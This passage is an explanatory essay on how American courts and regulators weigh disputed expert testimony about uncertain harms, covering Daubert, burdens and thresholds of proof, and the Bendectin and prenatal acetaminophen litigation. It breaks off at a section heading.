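# How courts and regulators handle qualified experts who disagree about uncertain harms

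## What courts and regulators must decide when experts disagree

Courts, government agencies and legislatures often have to act on a possible danger while qualified scientists still disagree about whether it is real. A jury must return a verdict on whether a drug injured a child. An agency must approve a pesticide or refuse it. Waiting for the research to settle is also a decision, because meanwhile the family goes without compensation or farmers keep spraying. Judges and regulators have developed rules for these situations over more than a century, mostly in disputes about drugs, chemicals and pollution. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers disagree about whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe.

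A harm is speculative if qualified people seriously dispute its existence, cause or probability when somebody has to decide what to do about it. The term describes only the state of knowledge at that time and is not meant to dismiss the harm. It once applied to the harm from lead in gasoline.

### Three kinds of speculative harm

Sometimes the injury is clear and experts disagree about its cause. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, gives the example of Bob, an electrician modeled on the plaintiff in a Supreme Court case. Bob is 37 and has lung cancer. He smokes heavily and the disease runs in his family, but he blames PCBs, industrial chemicals used in electrical transformers, which he has worked around for 18 years. Most scientists don't believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in people. Two tenured medical professors, both nationally known toxicologists, think they could, based on some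 mouse experiments and a reinterpretation of several studies of human populations.

To win damages, Bob has to prove both general and specific causation. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a reference manual for American judges, distinguishes the two. General causation is the claim that PCBs can cause lung cancer in people, and specific causation is the claim that they caused Bob's. Even if his professors are right about PCBs in general, he still faces the problem that smoking may have caused his cancer.

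In other disputes, experts agree that a substance can cause harm but disagree about how likely it is to do so at the levels people encounter. Toxicologists distinguish hazard, the capacity to cause harm, from risk, the probability and size of the harm at actual exposure. Their estimates of risk can differ widely even when they agree on the hazard, because the clearest evidence often comes from heavily exposed workers or animals given large doses, and they must extrapolate from it to much lower exposures, such as those from drinking tap water. A yes-or-no answer doesn't suit these cases well. According to a National Academies volume on risk assessment, decisions often depend on how potent a carcinogen is and where to set the exposure limit.

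Some harms have never occurred, such as a physics experiment destroying the Earth or an AI system escaping human control. Bob's lawyers can count cancers among other electricians, but here there are no victims to count. The experts therefore argue from theory, models and analogies with smaller events, and they may disagree about which analogy is right.

### What a judge asks in place of "who is right?"

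When experts disagree, courts usually break the dispute into narrower questions that a person without a science degree has some hope of answering, rather than deciding directly which expert is correct.

A court must decide whether the jury may hear the expert at all. Lawyers call this admissibility, and in American federal courts it is governed by Rule 702, the rule of evidence on expert testimony. Dillon describes the bar for qualifying as an expert as relatively low, since any of knowledge, skill, experience, training or education is enough. The opinion itself faces a harder test. If the other side objects, the party calling the expert must satisfy the judge that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. This screening is known as gatekeeping. But the National Academies chapter adds that judges should not prefer one valid scientific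 theory over another, so admitting an opinion does not mean endorsing it, and two experts who contradict each other can both testify.

Courts and regulators must also decide who has to prove what, and how convincingly. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, notes that lawyers use the phrase "burden of proof" both for which side loses if little or no evidence turns up and for how convinced the decision-maker must be. Here, the burden of proof is the rule on which side must prove its case, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how convinced that side must make the decision-maker. Most civil cases use the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, equates with a probability above 99%, though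 lawyers rarely put a number on it.

The burden of proof matters most when the experts are evenly split. Suppose Bob's jurors hear all the experts and still can't tell whether PCBs cause lung cancer. Bob loses, because he had to prove that they do. If the manufacturer had to prove that they don't, the same jurors would have to find for Bob on the same evidence.

When an agency has already made the decision, a court must decide how closely to check the agency's work. A deferential court accepts an agency's reasonable judgment even where the court might have judged otherwise. It lets the agency choose between two respectable bodies of scientific opinion, provided that the agency looked at the evidence and gave reasons for its choice.

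### Lawsuits, agencies and legislatures

The importance of these questions depends on who is deciding. In a private damages suit, the court decides whether one defendant must pay one person for a past injury. The verdict generally binds only the parties and does not settle the scientific question, so another jury can hear similar experts the following year and reach the opposite conclusion.

An agency considers future harm to a whole population, so it can restrict a chemical because it will probably kill some people among millions, even if no individual patient could ever show that it had harmed her. Companies or campaigners may then sue, but the judge usually doesn't decide the matter afresh and instead asks whether the agency stayed within the statute, considered the evidence and explained itself. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, American judges no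 longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, although they still defer considerably to agencies on the facts.

Legislators do not have to meet a burden of proof. They may ban a product on suspicion or leave it alone despite strong evidence of harm, and an American court will usually uphold an ordinary safety law if it can find any rational basis for it. Legislators also set the burdens of proof for everyone else. They can require an agency to demonstrate a danger before restricting a product, or require the maker to demonstrate safety before selling it. European legislators have adopted the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious possible harm before science has established it. These differences matter to scientists in the minority, because a toxicologist whose testimony a judge excludes may still persuade an agency to lower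 a limit or a committee to draft a bill.

### What each mistake costs

How sure should anyone be before acting? There is a simple way to think about this, which starts from the price of being wrong.

Suppose an agency is considering a ban on a chemical. It can make two mistakes. It can leave a dangerous chemical on sale, at a cost L in illness and death, or it can ban a harmless one, at a cost C in lost products, jobs and money. Call the probability that the chemical is dangerous p. Doing nothing then carries an expected loss of p × L, and a ban carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. The ban is the better bet when

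p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly failing to act costs nine times as much as wrongly acting, it drops to 10%, and at 99 times as much it drops to 1%. An agency in that last position should ban a chemical that is 98% likely to be harmless, which sounds strange until one remembers how lopsided the stakes are. (The formula counts the cost of a ban only when the ban turns out to be a mistake. If the precaution costs C either way, the threshold becomes C/L, which is nearly the same number whenever L is much the larger.)

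The courts' standards of proof fit this picture reasonably well. "More likely than not" makes sense if wrongly taking money from a company is about as bad as wrongly denying the same sum to Bob. In criminal law, the action is punishment, and the worse mistake is punishing the innocent. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his ratio is taken literally as how much worse one mistake is than the other, C is ten times L and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A standard of 99% implies that a wrongful conviction is 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

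Talbot Page argued for this kind of balancing in environmental regulation in 1978. As the National Academies volume summarises his argument, regulators do better to weigh the social costs of false negatives (dangerous things judged safe) and false positives (safe things judged dangerous) against each other than to try to avoid only one kind of error.

Scientists have good reason to try to avoid false positives, because later research builds on what the field accepts. They therefore call a substance toxic only when the chance of a false alarm is slight. According to a review of *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993), the philosopher Carl Cranor argues that this habit produces more false negatives and that a regulator may need a different balance. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) similarly object to the usual .05 cut-off for statistical significance.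 Under that cut-off, a finding is significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time, whether the possible harm is a rash or a thousand deaths. So a scientist who reports no established link and a regulator who restricts the substance anyway may agree about the evidence.

The formula C/(C + L) leaves out how a court's threshold changes what people do next. A doctor's decision to treat has no comparable effect, because it does not change whether the patient was ill to begin with. In Kaplow's model, the prospect of penalties deters harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones that might look harmful. Raising the amount of evidence needed for a penalty can even increase the number of harmless acts that are penalized, because more people feel safe enough to do them and a few are penalized by mistake. The right threshold for a rule that will govern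 a whole industry for years is therefore harder to find than the formula implies.

The bigger difficulty is that experts who disagree about a danger usually disagree about p. Suppose L is 99 times C, so that the threshold is 1%, and one expert puts the probability of harm at 20% while another puts it at 0.1%. The agency should act on the first estimate but not on the second. It could take a weighted average, and it should then act if it gives the worried expert more than about 4.5% of the weight, but choosing the weights means deciding how much to trust each expert, which is not a question about chemistry. For a harm that has never occurred, L may be so large that the threshold falls to one in a million, and there is seldom any data that could distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

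Kaivanto treats the science as an imperfect detector and asks what happens if people stop trusting it altogether. The evidence then no longer affects the decision, and each interest group relies on its own view of the expected costs, so the groups polarise even if everyone reasons correctly. He also doubts that anyone can credibly identify the error costs for general-purpose AI models, because they have so many possible uses. If he is right, C and L are open to dispute as well.

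### How a lay person can choose between experts

Judges, jurors and most legislators are lay people in nearly every science that comes before them. As Valerie Hans and Michael Saks observe in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, they need experts for matters beyond their own understanding, yet judges must also screen those experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the general problem its standard treatment in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice facing two rival experts, with no opinions in the field that he trusts and no time to acquire any, and asks what could justify the novice in believing one expert over the other. Scott Brewer had asked much the same question about judges and juries in "Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process" (1998), and reached a more pessimistic answer.

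Novices have difficulty judging experts by the quality of their arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that is weak evidence that the first knows more, since a well-coached witness can look fluent about anything. According to Dillon, Brewer rejects an expert's manner as a guide altogether and puts little faith in general logic either, because a juror may catch a flat self-contradiction but will rarely spot a statistical mistake.

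Credentials are not much more help to a novice. A degree is a judgment by other experts, so the novice needs some reason to trust those experts, and then the people who vouched for them. Dillon thinks this regress is tolerable in practice. He considers it a worse problem that opposing experts often have about equal credentials. Bob's two professors have tenure and national reputations, and the company could easily find two others who do too.

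Goldman argues against simply counting the experts on each side. He says agreement adds weight only if the people agreeing reached their views at least partly independently. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice learns no more from hearing a hundred followers than from hearing the guru. This follows from Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false. A novice who started at even odds should be 80% confident in the claim after hearing her. A second, fully independent expert of the same quality multiplies the odds by four again, which raises the novice's confidence to about 94%. But if the second expert is equally likely to echo the first whether the first is right or wrong, the multiplier is one, and the novice's confidence should stay at 80%.

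Goldman allows that near-unanimity among scientists who criticise one another's work may deserve real weight. When the numbers are closer, a smaller but more independent group can deserve more weight than a larger one, and a juror seldom knows who learned what from whom. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. But even Coady agrees that it is often a bad idea to decide by counting the experts on each side.

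Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Judges have long worried about experts for hire; in 1858 the Supreme Court complained that opposing expert opinions could be had "in any amount", a passage Susan Haack quotes in *Trials & tribulations*. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could come from companies choosing to fund studies of drugs they already expected to do well. A known interest is a reason to discount a witness, but it doesn't show that the witness is wrong. In court, witnesses on both sides usually have one. A bias that runs through a whole field, perhaps because alarming results bring in grants, is much harder for a novice to detect.

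Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. Most people today couldn't say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check. A novice can see that somebody who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, without learning any astronomy. But jurors have no opportunity to look up how often each witness has been right, and for many speculative harms there may be no record to look up. Disputes over the cause of a past injury can stay open for decades, and an expert on a catastrophe that has never happened has no record of predicting it. Success on related questions may count for something, but experts disagree about how much.

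Goldman's conclusion is mixed, since the clues together sometimes justify a choice between experts. Brewer sets a stricter test, which he calls intellectual due process and which requires decision-makers to be competent to judge the science. Nobody would accept a verdict if the court had tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red, even if the coin gave the right answer. In his view, a jury that chooses between experts on unreliable clues is doing effectively the same thing. The two disagree about how reliable a second-hand clue must be for a decision based on it to be more than a guess.

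Dillon accepts Brewer's diagnosis and would put scientists on court staff. Cheng, in *The Consensus Rule*, would have jurors decide whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, rather than whether it does. Lay jurors have a better chance of answering the question about belief correctly, but under this rule an expert in a small minority could be right, explain exactly why, and still lose.

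## Bendectin: how judges came to screen expert testimony

Cheng's proposal to have jurors follow the scientific community has a precedent. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court kept the results of an early lie detector out of a trial because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Federal and state courts widely adopted this test. Judges applying it had to find out what specialists thought of a method but did not need to understand it themselves, a job the National Academies chapter compares to counting heads. In 1993, the Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a pill for morning sickness.

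### The case against the drug

About 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took Bendectin between 1957 and 1982. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with limb reduction defects, in which an arm or leg does not develop fully, and their families blamed the drug. The suspicion was natural after the thalidomide disaster of the 1960s, when another drug taken in pregnancy caused the same type of defect.

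But some children have these defects even when their mothers took no drugs. Judge Alex Kozinski, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), a later appeals court ruling in the same case, put the background rate at about one birth in a thousand. At that rate, 17.5 million pregnancies would produce roughly 17,500 affected children even if Bendectin did nothing. Thousands of mothers could truthfully report taking the drug and having an affected child, and only a comparison with mothers who had not taken it could show whether it made a difference. Researchers had made that comparison many times, and every published study concluded that Bendectin was not a teratogen (a substance that causes birth defects). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 1980 that the available data did not demonstrate an association.

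The families' experts had impressive qualifications and disagreed with the company's. Some relied on experiments in which Bendectin caused defects in animals. Others pointed out that its chemical structure resembled that of drugs already suspected of causing birth defects. A third group reanalyzed other researchers' published data on human births and reported a statistical link that the original researchers had not found. Scientists use all of these methods, but each requires an inference that has to be justified. Animals can react differently from people, and similar molecules can have different effects. A reanalysis can catch something the first researchers missed, but it can also produce a false link if the analyst chooses which data to keep after seeing the results.

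The trial judge excluded this testimony in 1989 because experts in the field did not generally accept such methods as proof of causation. He then granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when one side has too little evidence for a jury to find in its favor. The appeals court agreed, and the families went to the Supreme Court.

### What replaced general acceptance

The justices unanimously rejected *Frye* as the exclusive test. Rule 702, as it took effect in 1975, allowed a qualified expert to testify if specialized knowledge would "assist" the jury, and it did not mention general acceptance. But the rule did use the phrase "scientific knowledge", which the Court took to mean that an opinion must come from the scientific method. Trial judges would now have to screen experts' methods for reliability themselves. The Court offered five factors to help, none of them decisive.

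A judge can ask whether anyone has tested, or could test, the theory or technique. The claim that Bendectin causes limb defects was testable, though the published tests had gone against it. A judge can also ask whether the work has been peer reviewed and published, since other specialists may catch mistakes that a lawyer would miss. The Court did not require publication, because a sound idea may be too new to have been published.

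The next two factors are a technique's known or potential error rate and whether standards control its use. Both suit laboratory techniques better than arguments about a body of research. The National Academies chapter gives the example of STRmix, a program for analyzing mixed DNA samples. It correctly excluded people who had not contributed to a sample 99.1% of the time, and a national association of forensic laboratories had written standards for such software. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for a toxicologist's reading of thirty papers. Kozinski remarked that it made little sense to ask about the error rate of the reanalyses in the Bendectin case.

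General acceptance survived as the fifth factor. A judge may still count heads, but may not stop there.

Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the majority was asking judges to become "amateur scientists". The majority told judges to exclude unreliable testimony but also recommended cross-examination as the remedy for evidence that was "shaky but admissible", and some judges concluded that they should admit shaky testimony.

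### The remand and the doubling of risk

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to apply the new test to Bendectin. In his opinion for that court, Kozinski also asked whether the experts had studied the subject before anyone hired them to testify. Findings that predate a lawsuit are harder to tailor to it, and when only a few people work on a subject, lawyers have less chance of finding one who will give the answer they want. None of the families' experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before joining the litigation, and after more than a decade of lawsuits, none had published on it.

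An expert without prior research or publications could still qualify by explaining each step of the method and citing an objective source, such as a textbook or a journal article, to show that at least a recognized minority of scientists used it. A minority opinion could therefore reach a jury. Kozinski found that the families had offered only their experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances. Because the law had changed during the case, he was inclined to let most of these experts fill the gaps. The exception was Dr. Palmer, who was the only one willing to say that Bendectin had caused these particular children's defects but had not explained how he ruled out every other cause.

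The families lost anyway, on relevance. California law required them to prove that Bendectin more likely than not caused their injuries, which Kozinski took to mean they had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

The reasoning uses relative risk (RR), the rate of a condition among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Call the background rate b. The rate among exposed people is then RR × b. Of these cases, b would have happened anyway, which leaves (RR − 1) × b extra cases. The share of exposed cases that are extra is

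(RR − 1) × b / (RR × b) = (RR − 1) / RR.

If nothing distinguishes one affected child from the others, courts treat this share as the probability that the drug caused that child's defect. The calculation below assumes a background rate of one in a thousand.

| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 exposed births | Expected anyway | Extra | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 23% |
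| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 67% |

The probability that Bendectin caused a plaintiff's birth defects exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2. None of the families' statistical experts claimed a relative risk that high, and most of the families' other experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" defects. Kozinski concluded that a relative risk below 2 may suggest that a drug causes birth defects but tends to disprove that it caused the plaintiff's defects.

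This standard can be harsh on people a drug did injure. Suppose Bendectin had raised the risk by 30%, which no published study found. Across 17.5 million pregnancies it would have injured about 5,250 children, and all of them would have lost in court, because the evidence would have shown only a 23% chance that the drug caused any one child's injury. Kozinski acknowledged this unfairness in a footnote. He thought it would also be unfair to pay everyone, since that would mean compensating about 17,500 other children whom the drug had not harmed, and he left the choice to the states. A regulator would treat the same 30% increase as thousands of preventable injuries.

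A plaintiff can sometimes strengthen her case by showing that she differs from the average person in a study. Kozinski imagined a birth defect associated with both smoking and drinking, where smoking multiplies the risk by 1.5 in the population as a whole. A smoker who never drinks could compare smokers with non-smokers among non-drinkers only, and might find that smoking more than doubles the risk in that group.

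Since the late 1980s, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have made the more basic objection that the formula can understate causation because it counts only extra cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unexposed workers develop a certain cancer by age 75, as do 150 of 1,000 similar workers exposed to a chemical. The relative risk is 1.5 and the formula gives 33%. If the chemical also brought on 40 of the other 100 cancers ten years early, it contributed to 90 of the 150 cases, or 60%, but a count at age 75 shows only the 50 extra ones. So even when a study is free of bias, the formula gives only a minimum for the probability of causation. The objection would not have helped the Bendectin families much, since the published studies had found no increase in risk, but it matters a great deal for plaintiffs with a relative risk of 1.5 or 1.8.

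### From data to conclusion

Dillon's Bob was based on Robert Joiner, an electrician whose experts said that PCBs had promoted his lung cancer. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court examined the studies they relied on. In one, infant mice exposed to PCBs developed a different kind of cancer from Joiner's, and nobody had reproduced the result in adult mice or another species. Of the four studies of people, two found no statistically significant link, one didn't mention PCBs, and the fourth found a link among people who had also been exposed to other carcinogens.

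In *Daubert* the Court had told judges to examine an expert's methods, not the conclusions. In *Joiner* it added that the two "are not entirely distinct", so a judge may exclude an opinion if there is too great an "analytical gap" between it and the data. Reviewing studies is a respectable method, but the expert must also explain how the particular studies support the conclusion.

An expert can sometimes close such a gap. In *Kennedy v. Collagen Corp.* (1998), which the National Academies chapter describes, a doctor blamed a cosmetic injection for a woman's lupus, although no study had linked the two. Studies had linked the injection to similar autoimmune disorders and found that it made the body produce the antibodies characteristic of lupus. The appeals court held that a jury should hear his testimony.

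Justice Stevens dissented from the Court's treatment of Joiner's experts. In his view, the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, although the experts had used a weight-of-evidence method, which considers them together. Scientists often reason this way, and several imperfect studies can support a conclusion that none could support alone. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses, such as a small sample in one and a poor measure of exposure in another. But a study that doesn't mention PCBs adds very little to a case about PCBs, however many other studies are considered with it.

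The Court also held that appeals judges should overturn a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert only for an abuse of discretion. This may have mattered as much as its point about the analytical gap, because two trial judges can hear the same expert, rule in opposite ways, and both be upheld.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the screening to experts who are not scientists. A tire analyst wanted to testify that a defect had caused a tire to fail. He had devised his own four-part test for ruling out causes such as underinflation, and he discounted some signs of improper inflation. The Court held that the trial judge could exclude his testimony. It said that experts of every kind must show the same intellectual rigor in court as in their ordinary work, and that judges may use whichever *Daubert* factors suit the field. For a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart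 at a sniff, for example, a judge could ask whether others in the trade would accept the tester's preparation.

### Judges who left it to the jury

In 2000 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules wrote these decisions into Rule 702. Many judges still treated whether an expert had enough data and had applied the methods reliably as questions of weight, meaning how much the jury should believe testimony it has heard. In one case described in the National Academies chapter, the trial judge held a hearing on two experts, said he did not "pretend to know enough" to exclude them, and let the jury hear both, which the appeals court called an abdication.

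Business groups pressed the complaint hardest. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020) quoted a court that had said testimony should go to the jury "in a close case", although the side offering the expert is supposed to lose a tie. The defense-side group Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ 2021) found that about 6% of the federal rulings it reviewed from 2020 cited both the more-likely-than-not standard and a presumption in favor of admitting experts. The two are inconsistent, but the figure doesn't show how many experts were wrongly admitted. Capra (2024), the committee's reporter since 1996, points out in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that a judge may call a weakness a matter of weight after properly finding the expert's basis sufficient.

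The committee also worried about forensic experts in criminal trials who claimed certainty that their methods could not support. It addressed both problems in an amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023. The side offering an expert must now demonstrate "to the court that it is more likely than not" that the testimony meets the rule's requirements, and the opinion itself must reflect a reliable application of the methods. An earlier draft used the phrase "preponderance of the evidence", which means the same thing as "more likely than not". The committee changed the wording after receiving more than 500 public comments. Almost all the hostile ones attacked the original phrase, according to the committee's report, reprinted in Open Casebook's *New Amendment to Fed. R. of Evidence 702 and Committee Note*.

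Defense lawyers have presented the amendment as a correction of courts that had stopped screening expert testimony. Trial Magazine (2025), written from the plaintiffs' side, calls it a reminder of the existing standard. The plaintiffs' lawyers have a point about the text, since *Daubert* already put the burden of showing reliability on the party offering the expert. But the amendment can still change results if many judges had forgotten that standard.

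The committee also says in its notes to the rule that reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so a jury may hear two experts who contradict each other. Appeals courts enforce this standard. In one case, after a fire destroyed a family's cabin, a trial judge accepted an investigator's methods but excluded his account of the cause as speculative and at odds with eyewitnesses. The appeals court reversed because weighing an expert against eyewitnesses is the jury's job.

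### Does screening favor defendants?

Rule 702 applies equally to both sides, but losing an expert hurts plaintiffs more. A plaintiff whose only expert on causation is excluded usually loses on summary judgment. A defendant in the same position can still win if the jury doubts the plaintiff's expert. When the Bendectin families argued that Merrell Dow's expert was inadmissible, Kozinski replied that it made no difference, because the company did not have to produce any evidence. So a judge who makes mistakes equally often about both sides' experts will still help defendants overall. If a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning before a jury, a one-in-five risk that the judge will exclude her expert lowers her overall chance to 48%.

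Judges became stricter after *Daubert*. In surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, 25% of judges in 1991 said they had limited or excluded some expert testimony in their most recent civil trial, and 41% said so in 1998. In a 2000 review of reported decisions, Michael Risinger found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants nearly always lost their challenges to the prosecution's experts. This suggests that judges don't apply one standard of reliability to everyone. The burden of proof is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because prosecutors carry a heavier burden than civil plaintiffs.

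Exclusion rates don't show whether the rulings were right, because lawyers change which experts they hire and challenge. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the research organization RAND studied 399 federal opinions from 1980 to 1999 and found that the exclusion rate rose after *Daubert* and later fell, as one would expect if lawyers had adapted. The wording of the test may also matter less than the fight over it suggests. Cheng and Albert Yoon (2005) reasoned that defendants who expected *Daubert* to help them would move more cases to federal court from states that still used *Frye*, but found no sign that they did.

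Defenders of screening reply that jurors cannot recognize unsound science, and that the way lawyers choose experts makes this worse. Capra cites a survey in which 84% of lawyers said that how adamantly an expert supported their position was important in choosing one. In at least two earlier Bendectin cases, juries found for the families and appeals courts threw out the verdicts because the evidence of causation was inadequate. Published research has continued to support the drug's safety. Merrell stopped selling Bendectin in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name.

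The reply depends on judges being better than jurors at evaluating scientific evidence, and the evidence that they are is weak. When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state judges, only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability or error rates, two of the ideas the Supreme Court told judges to use in *Daubert*. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges descriptions of a psychological study. Some versions had serious flaws, such as a missing control group, but the flaws made little difference to whether the judges would admit the study.

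Judges do have time, written argument from both sides, the power to appoint a neutral expert, and a duty to give reasons that another court can check. These help most when a careful outsider can see the defect. A judge needs no training in toxicology to notice that a study never mentions PCBs. In another case, Judge Richard Posner could see what was wrong when an expert looked for asbestos in a dead man's lung tissue with a test designed for building materials, which the expert had never tried on tissue before the lawsuit. The case for screening is weaker when qualified experts use accepted methods on a question that still divides their field. In *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*, for example, a judge excluded such experts, and an appeals court decided that she had gone too far.

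## Acetaminophen and autism: when a contested opinion may reach a jury

The experts in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* disagreed about acetaminophen, the painkiller sold in the US as Tylenol and known in much of the world as paracetamol. Families sued its makers and sellers for failing to warn that taking it in pregnancy could cause autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in the child. Unlike in the Bendectin litigation, where no published study had supported the families' claim, many studies had found a link, and scientists disagreed about what explained it.

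### A call for caution, and the replies

In 2021, thirteen researchers and clinicians published what they called a consensus statement, and 78 others signed it. The thirteen reviewed studies of animals and people and recommended that pregnant women take acetaminophen cautiously, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time. They did not conclude that the drug causes autism or ADHD.

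About fifty other specialists signed a letter objecting to precautionary advice based on inconclusive evidence, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists told doctors not to change their practice until better studies existed. They worried partly about what women would do instead. Untreated fever can harm a fetus, and some alternative painkillers are themselves linked to miscarriage and birth defects, as the lawyer Nathan Schachtman points out in Tortini's *Acetaminophen* (2026), a series of posts sharply critical of the litigation. A mistaken warning about acetaminophen could therefore injure some children. The two groups could have agreed on the probability that the drug is dangerous and still given different advice.

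The FDA began tracking the question in 2014. In its reviews up to 2023, the agency acknowledged that some researchers had found associations, but said each time that it could not determine causation because the studies had weaknesses and their results were inconsistent.

A scientist can recommend caution without believing that a drug causes harm. The families needed experts who would testify that acetaminophen can cause autism, because all fifty states require some evidence of general causation in cases like these. The families began suing within months of the consensus statement, and a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Judge Denise Cote in New York.

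### When the real cause may run in the family

Autism and ADHD are highly heritable. National Law Review's *Don't Undermine Daubert* (2026), an opinion piece supporting Cote, gives estimates that genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in autism and 74% in ADHD. Other causes are still possible, but high heritability makes confounding a serious possibility. Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both who is exposed and who becomes ill, making a harmless exposure look harmful.

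Suppose that acetaminophen has no effect on ADHD, and that 2,000 of 10,000 children come from families with a genetic predisposition to it. In those families 15% of children develop ADHD, compared with 5% in other families. Suppose the same genes also cause headaches, so that 40% of the predisposed mothers take acetaminophen in pregnancy, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 2,400 exposed children, 200 (8.3%) develop ADHD, and of the 7,600 unexposed children, 500 (6.6%) do. The genes alone produce a relative risk of about 1.27.

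Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share much of their upbringing and genetic inheritance, so a predisposition that runs in the family affects both sides of the comparison. *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability* (Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues, 2024) used Swedish records of about 2.5 million children to make this comparison. Across the whole population, exposed children had a 5% higher rate of autism and a 7% higher rate of ADHD. In the sibling comparison, the exposed child's rate was about 2% lower for both conditions, a difference that chance could easily produce.

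In Norway, Kristin Gustavson and colleagues (2021) studied women who took acetaminophen for 29 days or more while pregnant. Their children had about twice the usual rate of ADHD diagnoses, but the increase was about 6% when they were compared with siblings who had not been exposed for that long. Few families had siblings whose exposure differed in this way, and the result was compatible with anything from roughly half the risk to double.

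Sibling comparisons can also hide a real effect. The Swedish records show acetaminophen use in only about 7.5% of pregnancies, though around half of pregnant women are usually estimated to take it. If many of the "unexposed" siblings were exposed, the researchers were partly comparing exposed children with each other. Andrea Baccarelli, the families' main expert, argued that if the drug does its damage partly through genetic factors that siblings share, comparing siblings removes some of that damage from the result along with the confounding. These objections are reasonable, but they only explain how the studies could have missed an effect and are not evidence that one exists.

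### From an association to a cause

It is unethical to randomly assign pregnant women to take a suspected toxin for months, so epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, have to infer causes from observation. Many use a set of considerations that the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. Hill assumed that researchers applying them had already found a clear-cut association that they would not attribute to chance. Researchers also have to consider whether bias or confounding could have produced the association.

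The researcher then asks how strong the association is and whether different investigators find it in different populations. The exposure must come before the disease. The case for causation is stronger if higher doses go with more disease and if the disease becomes less common when exposure stops. A plausible biological mechanism also supports causation, as does agreement with what else scientists know about the disease. It also helps if the exposure is associated with one disease rather than many, but this specificity is not required, since smoking causes lung cancer and many other diseases. Hill also allowed analogies with established causes.

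Any factor except the order in time can be missing without ruling out causation, and strong evidence on one may make up for weak evidence on another. Because the factors are not added up into a score, two epidemiologists can apply the same list to the same studies and reach different conclusions.

A scientist using the weight-of-evidence method collects more kinds of evidence: case reports, clinical observations, animal experiments, laboratory work, exposure data and studies of human populations. She judges how sound each piece is and what it can contribute, considers other explanations, and decides whether the evidence as a whole supports a causal conclusion. Scientists often use the Bradford Hill factors in that last step.

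In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), an appeals court in Boston accepted this kind of reasoning. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician who had worked around benzene, developed a form of leukemia so rare that even large studies of workers would contain few cases. His expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, combined several lines of evidence. Scientists already accepted that benzene causes the broader family of leukemias that includes Milward's. Smith argued that these leukemias probably start in the same kind of blood-forming cell, and that benzene damages chromosomes and disrupts an enzyme in ways that could produce Milward's type.

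The trial judge found each line of evidence inadequate and excluded Smith. The appeals court reversed, saying the judge should have considered whether the evidence, taken together, supported the inference, and that he had taken sides on questions scientists could reasonably dispute. The ruling was close to what Justice Stevens had wanted in *Joiner*, but Smith, unlike Joiner's experts, had satisfied the court that he could connect his evidence to his conclusion. Milward still lost in the end, because he had no admissible expert testimony that benzene had caused his own leukemia.

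An expert who has already chosen a conclusion can use this method to give the most weight to whatever supports it, so courts ask experts to explain their weighting. The judges in the acetaminophen litigation disagreed about how closely to check that explanation.

### The trial judge's objections

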